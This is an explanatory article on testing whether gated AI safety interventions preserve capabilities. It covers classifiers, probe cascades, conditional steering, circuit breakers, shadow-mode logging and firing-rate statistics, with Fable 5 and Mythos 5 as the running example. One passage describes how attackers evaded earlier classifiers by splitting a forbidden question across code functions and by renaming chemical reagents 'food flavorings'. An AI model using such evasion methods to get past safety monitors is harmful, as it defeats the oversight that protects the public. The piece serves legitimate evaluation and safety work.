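# Testing whether a rarely triggered safety intervention preserves a model's capabilities

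## How gated safety interventions work

A gated safety intervention acts on an AI model only when a detector flags a request. Companies that run large language models use these interventions to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, for instance, without affecting its other work. To find out whether a safety intervention has made a model less capable, evaluators usually compare the model's scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) with and without the intervention. Equal scores may be very weak evidence that a gated intervention preserves capabilities, because the detector may flag few of the benchmark's tasks.

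Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same set of mathematics problems with and without its safeguard, and the detector flags none of them. Both runs do the same computation on every problem, so the scores will match, apart from differences caused by randomness in how the model picks its words. They would match even if the safeguard ruined every answer it changed.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, come close to this. They share one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but have different levels of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has extra detectors for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lifts some of these for the vetted partners who get Mythos 5.

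*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an unnamed tester's results from giving Fable 5 120 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguard blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and none of the 15 high-school mathematics questions. The sample is tiny, but a larger independent evaluation by Vals AI shows a similar pattern. Vals AI let an older model answer whatever Fable 5 refused. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), this mainly affected four benchmarks of coding, science and general knowledge, which do not include ProofBench, the company's mathematics benchmark.

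### The parts of a gated system

The detector, or gate, computes a score from either the text of the conversation or the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the model produces as it processes text. If the score passes a threshold, the gate fires and the request takes the flagged path, where the intervention acts. Otherwise, the request takes the unflagged path and the model answers as usual. The intervention may be a refusal, a change to the model's activations, or a fallback, which means handing the request to another, usually weaker model.

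In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that Anthropic built to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For many of their comparisons, they chose each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. The table shows both kinds of error, misses and false alarms, with invented counts for 10,000 requests.

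| | Gate fires | Gate does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the request | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Policy allows the request | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The 99 firings on allowed requests are false positives. The false-positive rate is their share of all allowed requests, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of forbidden requests on which the gate fires, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of all firings are false positives, because allowed requests are so much more common than forbidden ones. A mathematics benchmark contains only allowed requests, so it can be used to estimate the false-positive rate on mathematics but not recall.

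The word "allowed" in these definitions refers to the policy behind the gate, which may be stricter than common sense. For example, Fable 5's safeguard blocked a biology question about natural selection in giraffes, and the tester counted the block as a false positive. But Anthropic had deliberately made the policy broad. It explained in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it was routing most requests related to biology and chemistry to another model for the time being. Judged by that policy, the gate worked correctly, and any fault lies in the policy. Before counting false positives, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge blocks by the policy or by common sense.

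### Classifiers that block or hand over

The most common gate is a classifier, a separate model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's earlier system used two. One checked the user's prompt before the model answered, and the other checked the answer as it was generated, without access to the prompt. Attackers evaded the prompt classifier by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a long piece of code, and the answer classifier by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings".

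Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with what they call an exchange classifier, and found that it could do without the output classifier as well. It works in this order:

1. It reads the prompt alone and gives it a score.
2. If the prompt passes, the model begins to answer, and the classifier scores the growing answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words), each time with the prompt in view.
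3. If any of these scores crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

This gate therefore has many chances to fire during a single request. Other things being equal, a long worked solution presumably gives it more chances than a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, so a benchmark's format may affect how often the gate fires as much as its subject does.

What happens after an intervention fires depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at launch Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user so. The programming interface, which developers use to send requests from their own software, blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, but developers could switch on a fallback. Two evaluators testing "Fable 5" in the same week could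 therefore measure different systems, because Opus 4.8 would answer flagged biology questions in the apps, while the programming interface would block them by default.

Interventions also differ in the traces they leave. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event but not in the text of the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An evaluator who saved only the answers could not have told which model wrote them.

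### Cascades

Running a capable classifier over every word of every conversation takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it was meant to improve on. To reduce this, they used a cascade, in which a detector that needs very little compute checks everything and the more demanding classifier runs only when the detector flags a possible problem.

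The low-compute detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's own activations. At each token, it multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results into a single number. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The system takes a running average of the probe's output over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

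When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The final score then combines both detectors:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, a number that is positive when the detector leans towards "harmful" and negative when it leans towards "harmless". If the probe gives an exchange 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.6. This leans slightly towards "harmless" because the stronger classifier's score outweighs the probe's. The probe's score is still included because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. On a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the two agreed less closely than a pair of ordinary classifiers did.

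The probe can have many false positives, since escalation affects the user only by perhaps delaying the response for a moment. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

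If both percentages count the same units, only about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal. In the other escalated exchanges, the user received the answer the model would have given anyway. For capability testing, a firing is the decision that switches the intervention on, which in this cascade is the final verdict. Counting escalations instead would overstate the number of affected answers about a hundredfold.

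### Conditional steering

A gate can also switch on a change inside the model. Steering means adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. Researchers can find a vector that makes a model refuse by comparing its activations when it refuses with its activations when it complies. Without a gate, adding this vector makes the model refuse nearly everything. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small model steered this way declined to name two countries that use the euro.

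Their solution was a second vector to serve as the gate. They built it as follows:

1. They generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with an ordinary instruction.
2. They ran both kinds through the model and recorded the activations at each layer.
3. They extracted the direction along which the two kinds differ most. This is the condition vector, *c*.
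4. They searched automatically for the layer and the threshold that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

When a new prompt arrives, the system compares the model's activations, *h*, with the part of *h* that lies along *c*. In its basic form this similarity comes down to the cosine of the angle between *h* and *c*, ignoring its sign: 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The update to the activations is then

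*h*′ = *h* + *f* · *α* · *v*

where *v* is the steering vector, *α* sets its strength, and *f* is the switch. If the similarity passes the threshold, *f* is 1 and the system adds the vector. Otherwise *f* is 0. (At some layers the harmful prompts fall below the threshold instead of above it, so the search also picks the direction of the comparison.) Once the condition is met, the system goes on adding the vector at every later step, so a single firing colours the whole remainder of the answer. None of this alters the model's weights.

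With the condition vector in place, the small model did answer the question about the euro, but its list began with the European Union, which is not a country. This mistake came from the model itself, and a gate that stays shut leaves such mistakes unchanged.

Anthropic's first safeguard against the use of Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models changed the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to Fable 5's system card. Within days of the launch, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

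### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrained the model so that it disrupts its own activations when it begins to produce harmful text. This method doesn't need a separate switch to turn the intervention on.

The training needs two collections of examples. The circuit breaker set holds harmful text. The retain set holds ordinary conversations, along with harmless questions that over-cautious models tend to refuse. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference, and training pulls the new model in two directions:

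- On harmful text, the rerouting loss measures the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original's. Training drives it down to zero and no further, at which point the new activations stand at right angles to the ones that used to produce the harmful answer.
- On retained text, the retain loss measures the distance between the new activations and the original ones. Training pushes this distance towards zero as well, which keeps the model as it was.

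At the start all the weight is on rerouting. The balance shifts steadily, and by the end the two losses count equally.

The finished model has no score or threshold and writes no log, so an evaluator must infer whether the breaker has "fired" on a given text. Zou and colleagues did this by running the original and retrained models on the same text and comparing their activations layer by layer. In one test, they wrote the first words of a harmful answer themselves. The activations began to diverge sharply before the model had generated any words, from layer 10 onwards. Layer 10 was one of the two layers they had targeted in training. With another prompt and a different model, the divergence began only after generation had started.

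The method requires the original model and access to both models' activations. It measures the degree of disruption, whereas a log would record whether the intervention triggered, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. An outsider who sees only text has to infer that the intervention triggered from signs in the output, such as an answer that collapses into nonsense or abruptly becomes a refusal.

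### Which answers each design can change

A classifier reads text and a probe reads activations, and neither changes what it reads. If the gate does not trigger, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without the gate. The same is true of conditional steering, because *h*′ equals *h* when *f* is 0. All of these designs therefore leave unflagged answers unchanged by construction. Anthropic relied on this when it described Fable 5's performance in sessions without a fallback as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again describes two configurations with identical weights.

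The guarantee covers only the gate. If the safeguarded product also has different hidden instructions or a lower limit on answer length, its unflagged answers can differ for those reasons. The guarantee also holds only until the gate first fires. In a task with many steps, a fallback at step 12 may leave the weaker model to do all the remaining steps, and even if the original model resumes, it has to build on the weaker model's work.

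Circuit breakers offer no such guarantee, because retraining alters the weights that produce every answer. The retain loss penalises drift only on the ordinary text in the retain set and text that resembles it, and it does not force that drift to exactly zero. Any answer, including one to a mathematics question, may therefore change slightly. An ordinary benchmark tests how well the retain loss preserved the model's behaviour. When Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench fell from 8.05 to 8.00. That average cannot distinguish a slight drift across all the answers from a few answers in which the breaker triggered wrongly.

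Zou and colleagues also used the same training data to build a gate with an on/off switch. They trained probes to distinguish the model's activations on the circuit breaker set from those on the retain set. As soon as the probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. This version stopped somewhat fewer attacks than the retrained model, but its threshold can be adjusted, its firings can be counted, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

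## Checking whether a benchmark triggers the gate at all

If a gate leaves unflagged answers unchanged, any loss of capability must come from the flagged ones. The effect on a benchmark score then depends on how often the gate fires and how much worse the system does when it fires. An evaluator can't determine either number from only the overall scores with and without the gate.

### Why rare firings vanish in an average

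Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and the gate fires on *k* of them. Let *a* be the score on a task without the safeguard and *b* the score on the same task with it. The overall loss is the average of *a* − *b* over all *N* tasks. On unflagged tasks *a* equals *b*, so only the *k* flagged tasks add anything to the sum:

overall loss = (sum of *a* − *b* over flagged tasks) / *N*

Multiplying and dividing by *k* gives

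overall loss = (*k* / *N*) × (sum of *a* − *b* over flagged tasks) / *k*

Here *k*/*N* is the firing rate, and the rest is the average drop on flagged tasks, or conditional loss. So:

overall loss = firing rate × conditional loss

If a safeguard lowers the score on flagged tasks from 90% to 40% but fires on only 0.1% of tasks, the overall score drops by 0.001 × 50, or 0.05 percentage points.

No ordinary benchmark can detect a loss of about 0.05 points from the overall scores, because a model's score varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is about 25 times the loss. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 640,000 questions. If the gate fires at random on one question in a thousand, a benchmark of 1,000 questions also has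 a 37% chance of containing no flagged questions.

| Firing rate | Flagged tasks per 1,000 | Overall loss if flagged tasks lose 10 points | Overall loss if flagged tasks lose 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 10 |

The identity also limits the overall loss to the firing rate, because a task can't lose more than its whole score. A gate that fires on 0.1% of tasks can lower the score by at most 0.1 points, even if the intervention replaces every flagged answer with gibberish. An evaluator who knows the firing rate can therefore tell, before comparing any scores, whether a benchmark can show a loss.

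Dividing the overall loss by the firing rate gives the conditional loss, but it also magnifies the noise. On a 100-point scale, a 1-point uncertainty in the overall loss becomes a 20-point uncertainty in the conditional loss at a firing rate of 5%, and a 1,000-point uncertainty at 0.1%.

All of this assumes that unflagged answers stay the same. Where they may not, as with circuit breakers or a product with different hidden instructions, the formula needs another term:

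overall loss = firing rate × conditional loss + (1 − firing rate) × average loss on unflagged tasks

When the gate rarely fires, a small drop on unflagged tasks can easily lower the overall score more than a large drop on flagged ones. At a firing rate of 0.1%, losing 0.05 points on unflagged tasks lowers the overall score about as much as losing 50 points on flagged ones.

### Running the gate in shadow mode

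Reading a benchmark's tasks can be a poor way to judge whether any would trigger the gate. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance. The safeguarded Fable 5.1 scored lower on it than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributed to its cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that none of those task areas is cybersecurity.

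The reliable way is to run the gate on every item in shadow mode, where the gate logs its decisions but the system ignores them. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Keep the conditions the same in every run: the model version, hidden instructions, tools and length limits. Fix the sampling too, either by having the model always choose the most probable next token or by starting its random-number generator from the same seed.
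2. Run every item with the gate in shadow mode. Save each answer, the gate's highest score, and the point at which the gate first fired.
3. List the items on which it fired. If the list is empty, the benchmark provides no evidence about what the intervention costs, and there is no reason to go on.
4. Run the benchmark again with the intervention switched on, and compare the answers item by item. Unflagged items should have identical answers.
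5. Score the flagged items alone, with and without the intervention. The difference is the conditional loss.

Suppose the gate fires on 6 of 2,000 items, and the model solves 5 of those 6 without the intervention but only 2 with it. Accuracy drops by 50 percentage points on the items that trigger the gate, but by only 0.15 points across the whole benchmark. Comparing overall scores from two separate runs would almost certainly miss this loss. Six items are far too few to estimate its size precisely, but they show that the intervention made some answers worse.

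A gate that reads the answer as well as the prompt may fire on one attempt at a task and not on the next, because the model words its answer differently. If the model attempts each task several times, the log should therefore have an entry for every attempt. In a task with many steps, the shadow log is reliable only up to the first firing. After that, the live system would have taken different steps, so later firings in the log might not have happened.

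Unflagged answers sometimes differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Many servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the arithmetic rounds, which occasionally changes a word. An evaluator can measure this by running the benchmark twice with the intervention off and counting the mismatches. If a run with the intervention on differs from an off run on noticeably more unflagged items than the two off runs differ from each other, the two systems differ in some other way.

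An outsider usually can't put a company's gate into shadow mode. The next best option is to run the live product and record each time the gate fires. According to Anthropic, its API responses record each refusal, with a category, and each automatic fallback. This gives the outsider a list of flagged items, but not the stronger model's answers to them, which are needed to calculate the conditional loss.

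### A defence that never acted

Comparing answers directly can show whether a benchmark triggers the gate when comparing scores can't. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO, a defence that other researchers designed for models that accept images. ECSO lets the model answer, then asks it whether its own answer is harmful. If the model says yes, ECSO has it describe the image and answer again using the description instead of the image.

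When a prompt has no image to describe, the ECSO implementation returns the model's first answer. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 text-only prompts through one of Google's Gemini models, with and without ECSO, and had the model always choose its most probable next word. The answers were byte-identical on all 100 prompts, but an automated judge rated 69% of them harmful without the defence and 68% with it. The one-point difference presumably came from the judge. Someone who saw only the two percentages might have concluded that the defence helped slightly.

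ECSO did act when the prompt included an image, even one unrelated to the request. A text-only capability benchmark would therefore have shown no loss from ECSO, even if it made answers to questions with images worse. Most mathematics and coding benchmarks are text-only, so an evaluator could easily miss such a loss.

### Trigger analysis in online experiments

Companies that run websites worked out years ago how to handle this problem in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the groups. If only a few users encounter the new feature, the rest dilute its effect. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, wrote that some search-engine features trigger on less than 0.1% of traffic. On Bing, a rarely triggered feature typically moved the overall figures by less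 than 0.1%.

Microsoft's remedy was trigger analysis, which restricts the comparison to users the change could have affected. Deng and Hu required it for any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic. Spotify's *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis* gives "exposure filters" as another name for it and refers readers to a book chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020).

Affected users are easy to find in the group that gets the new feature, because the software can log each time it appears. The other group never sees the feature, so the software has to work out when it would have appeared and log that instead. Engineers call this counterfactual logging. Shadow mode does the same for a safety gate, logging when the gate would have intervened.

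Analysts calculate the overall effect by multiplying the effect on triggered users by the share of users who triggered the feature. The furniture retailer Wayfair checked this calculation on an experiment with AI review summaries. The effect was 0.20% among the 34% of customers who encountered the summaries, which gives an overall effect of about 0.07%. That was close to the near-zero effect Wayfair had measured across all customers.

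Leaving out the unaffected users also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a group has *n* users, a share *p* of them trigger the feature, and individual outcomes have variance *σ*². The average over everyone has variance *σ*²/*n*. The average over triggered users alone has a larger variance, *σ*²/(*pn*), because there are fewer of them. But converting that average to an overall effect means multiplying it by *p*, which multiplies the variance by *p*² and leaves *pσ*²/*n*. At a trigger rate of 5%, this is a twentieth of the variance of the average over everyone, which agrees with the figure in *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2021).

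Some of Deng and Hu's practical advice also applies to benchmarks. They recommend comparing the untriggered data as well, to check that the change had no effect there. When a feature's effect outlasts the visit, they keep all of a user's visits from the first trigger onwards, including those in which the feature never appeared. If an AI agent hands over to a weaker model halfway through a task, the effect also lasts, so the evaluator should compare whole attempts and not just the flagged steps.

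They also warn that the identity can fail when a score is an average of averages. In their example, a feature saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two visits, and another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The users save an average of 50 and 2 milliseconds per visit, so the mean saving per user is 26. The identity multiplies the average saving on triggered visits, 60 milliseconds, by the average trigger rate, 30%, which gives 18. This is too low because the user who triggered the feature more often also saved more time per triggered visit. A benchmark that averages scores across subjects, weighting them equally however many questions each has, can have the same problem. Applying the identity within each subject and then averaging the results avoids it.

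Trigger analysis can also work without a log. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* defines a trigger as any case in which the old and new versions produce different outputs. This definition suits circuit breakers, which have no gate to log. Finding every trigger means running both versions on every input, which takes a lot of compute, so the paper proposes estimating how common triggers are from a sample.

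### Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1

For one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic published how often safeguards fired along with the scores. The benchmark has 89 command-line coding tasks, and a full run makes five attempts at each, for 445 trials. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Anthropic included those results in Fable 5's score.

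The overall loss is 88.0 − 84.3, or 3.7 points. If it all came from flagged trials, the loss on those trials is 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points. The system may therefore have been much worse for users whose tasks triggered the safeguard, even though the overall scores differ only slightly.

But the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance. Treating the 445 trials as independent, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 445), or 1.5 points, for Mythos 5, and 1.7 points for Fable 5. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or about 2.3 points, and the gap is 1.6 times that. If the safeguards made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval for the overall loss runs from about −0.8 to 8.2 points. Dividing both ends by 0.209 gives a conditional loss of roughly −4 to 39 points, so the data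 are consistent with both no loss and a severe one.

This calculation is rough, because five attempts at the same task are not independent. If a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others, its score will vary less from run to run than the formula implies, and the 3.7 points would be stronger evidence of a real loss. On a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Anthropic found that a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. However, generalising to new tasks adds uncertainty, because the result depends partly on which 89 tasks the benchmark includes. More attempts at the same tasks won't remove that uncertainty.

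Even taken at face value, 18 points is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. If the flagged trials were typical, and Opus 4.8 did as well after taking over as it does alone, the overall loss would have been 0.209 × 5.3, or 1.1 points. Fable 5 would have scored 86.9%, 2.6 points more than it did.

Perhaps Opus 4.8 is unusually weak on the flagged tasks. For this to be the full explanation, the 21% of trials that were flagged would have to account for about 70% of the gap between the two models (3.7 of the 5.3 points). That is possible if the safeguards tend to trigger on harder tasks, where a stronger model has more of an advantage. Switching models mid-task might also lower the score, since Opus 4.8 could do worse when continuing from another model's files and plan than when starting from scratch. Or the remaining 2.6 points may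 be noise, since they are only a little more than one standard error.

Results for the individual trials could separate these explanations. On the flagged tasks alone, Mythos 5's score minus Opus 4.8's would give the loss from using a weaker model, and Opus 4.8's score minus Fable 5's would give the loss from switching midway. The two add up to the conditional loss. Restricting the comparison to the flagged tasks would also roughly halve the standard error of the conditional loss, from about 11 points.

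To do this properly, Anthropic would need to run Fable 5's safeguards in shadow mode during the Mythos 5 run and record which trials would have set them off. Otherwise, only the Fable 5 run has a record of when the safeguards fired. Deng, Yuan and colleagues call this "one-sided triggering" and developed a method for estimating the overall effect from such data with less noise.

### Scores published without a firing rate

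On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. Anthropic averaged each score over five runs but did not report how often the safeguards fired. The same rough calculation as before gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference, so the half-point gap could easily be noise.

If the gap is real, the 0.5-point overall loss equals the safeguards' firing rate times the average loss on flagged tasks, and both of those are unknown. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on this benchmark, 6.9 points below Mythos 5. If flagged tasks lost 6.9 points on average, the safeguards fired on about 7% of tasks. If flagged tasks lost 50 points, a firing rate of 1% would give the same overall loss. The scores on the harder SWE-bench Pro, 80.3% and 80%, are just as ambiguous. Either benchmark's result could come from a safeguard that fires fairly often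 but does little harm, or from one that rarely fires but severely reduces performance when it does.

ProgramBench is at the opposite extreme, with a fallback rate of 100% according to a chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its tasks require a model to rebuild a program from the compiled version, a category of work that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5 in June. At a 100% fallback rate, the overall loss equals the conditional loss, so the benchmark shows the full effect of the safeguard. But the fallback model does nearly all the work, so the score reveals little about Fable 5.

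Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 also lack a firing rate. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. The 5.1-point difference is about two standard errors of the difference. paddo concluded that the difference is real, and it probably is, though chance alone would produce one as large about one time in 25. Because the overall loss can't exceed the firing rate, a true loss of 5.1 points would mean that the safeguards fired in at least 5.1% of trials. If they fired in exactly 5.1%, every flagged trial would have gone from success to failure. If they fired in 20%, the loss among flagged trials would be about 25 points.

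When the first pair of models came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, asked for both models' scores on every benchmark, along with a "hit safeguard %" for each. Anthropic is well placed to provide these figures. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products are still one underlying model with different safeguards, so each new release allows the same comparison.

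## Counting and reporting how often the gate fires

Mowshowitz proposed a "hit safeguard %" for every benchmark, but its definition needs to specify whether it counts requests or tasks. Suppose a model sends 5,000 requests while working through a benchmark of 100 long coding tasks. If the gate fires on 20 of those requests, all within two tasks, it has fired on 0.4% of requests but 2% of tasks. Only the task percentage limits how far the benchmark score can have dropped, because the benchmark scores tasks, not requests.

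A firing rate is hard to interpret without six details:

1. The unit, such as one step of an agent's work, one request, one attempt at a task, or one session. "Session" needs its own definition, since products may differ in when they end one.
2. The denominator, meaning the number of units the gate checked, along with any that the evaluator dropped because of errors or timeouts.
3. The population, which is either a named benchmark or the traffic of particular users over particular dates.
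4. The gate's version and threshold.
5. The stage of the cascade, meaning whether the count covers escalations or final decisions.
6. An interval that shows how far chance could have moved the figure.

An evaluator can report all six details in one sentence, for example by writing that version 3 of a gate, at its production threshold, made a final decision to intervene on 6 of 2,000 questions (0.30%, 95% interval 0.11% to 0.65%) from a named benchmark, with one attempt at each and none dropped.

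### Published rates side by side

Few published rates come with all of this. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% for the cascade that replaced that pair. Anthropic wrote in its Fable 5 launch post that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded a fallback in about 8% of tasks.

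| Published rate | Share of what | Population | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (2025) | Conversations, counting only extra refusals | 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | Final decision |
| 0.05% (January 2026) | Queries | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Final decision |
| 5.5% (January 2026) | "Traffic" | The same month | Escalation by the probe |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions | Early use of Fable 5 | Final decision |
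| About 8% (June 2026) | Tasks | Ten benchmarks in one index | Final decision |

A session can contain many queries, so a rate per session will usually be higher than a rate per query, even for the same gate. The roughly hundredfold increase in the percentages for Anthropic's gates between January and June 2026 therefore doesn't show that the gates became a hundred times more sensitive. Part of the increase may come from broader coverage, because Fable 5's gate covers far more topics than the earlier one, which checked only for help with weapons.

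Anthropic called the "under 5%" figure early data and published no interval for it or definition of a session. The post also says that more than 95% of sessions have no fallback. The two figures may not be equivalent, because the API blocks flagged requests by default, and a blocked request involves no fallback.

Artificial Analysis's rate is higher than Anthropic's, apparently mainly because it measured a different population of prompts. Most of its fallbacks came from science questions, and the rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and its own knowledge benchmark. Other testers chose tasks even closer to the gate's topics. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The firing rate for Fable 5 at launch could therefore be almost any number, depending on the prompts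 tested.

Even two figures from the same evaluation may have different denominators. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, evaluators reported that the safeguards stopped Fable 5 on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The overall rate should be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. With 35% of tasks diverted, that average is 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% would require a diverted share of about 15%. The 35% may include tasks that the evaluators left out of the pass rates, or they may have used a looser rule to count refusals than to sort the scores.

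### Total refusals, extra refusals and firings

The 0.38% from 2025 is the increase in the refusal rate, in percentage points, when the classifiers were added. Sharma and colleagues measured it by comparing refusals with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later cited it as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic", which would normally mean the total refusal rate.

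An invented example with 10,000 requests shows how far apart these quantities can be:

| | Model alone would refuse | Model alone would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate fires | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Gate does not fire | 78 | 9,862 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the intervention is a refusal, the guarded system refuses 138 requests, including the 60 on which the gate fires and another 78 that the model refuses by itself. The total refusal rate is 1.38% and the gate's firing rate is 0.60%, but the refusal rate increases by only 0.38 percentage points because the model would have refused 22 of the 60 flagged requests anyway. An increase in refusals is a lower limit on the firing rate, so Sharma and colleagues' classifiers may have fired on more than 19 of the 5,000 conversations.

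The comparison between 0.38% and 0.05% is also flawed because different teams measured different systems. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the two-classifier design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The new cascade's 0.050% is about a third lower than that, whereas comparing it with 0.38% would suggest a reduction of 87%. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final cascade needed far less computing power than either and held up better against attackers.

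### Versions, thresholds and stages

Sharma and colleagues built several versions of their system, and the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The version behind the 0.38% figure followed a narrower policy that covered only chemical weapons. In the paper's best-known safety result, attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the 44% prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked across all the test questions. Nobody tested the 0.38% version that way, so quoting the two results together would wrongly imply that they describe the same system.

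How often Fable 5's gate fires also depends heavily on its settings. When Anthropic put the model back into service after a suspension, it said that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic has since retuned the gate, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. This relative change doesn't show how often the gate fires, because it could mean a drop from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%.

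A report needs to give both the gate's threshold and the population used to set it, because gates that fire equally often on one population can fire at different rates on another. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems were each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073%, almost twice the other's 0.038%.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 compares several models' gates on samples of real traffic. Anthropic drew one sample, of conversations about finding software vulnerabilities, from the output of its monitoring probes. For another, a language model picked out the purely defensive sessions from cybersecurity-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the defensive sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The comparison is fair because every gate ran on the same traffic. But the block rates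 don't estimate how often an ordinary user would trigger the gate, because Anthropic chose samples close to the gate's topic.

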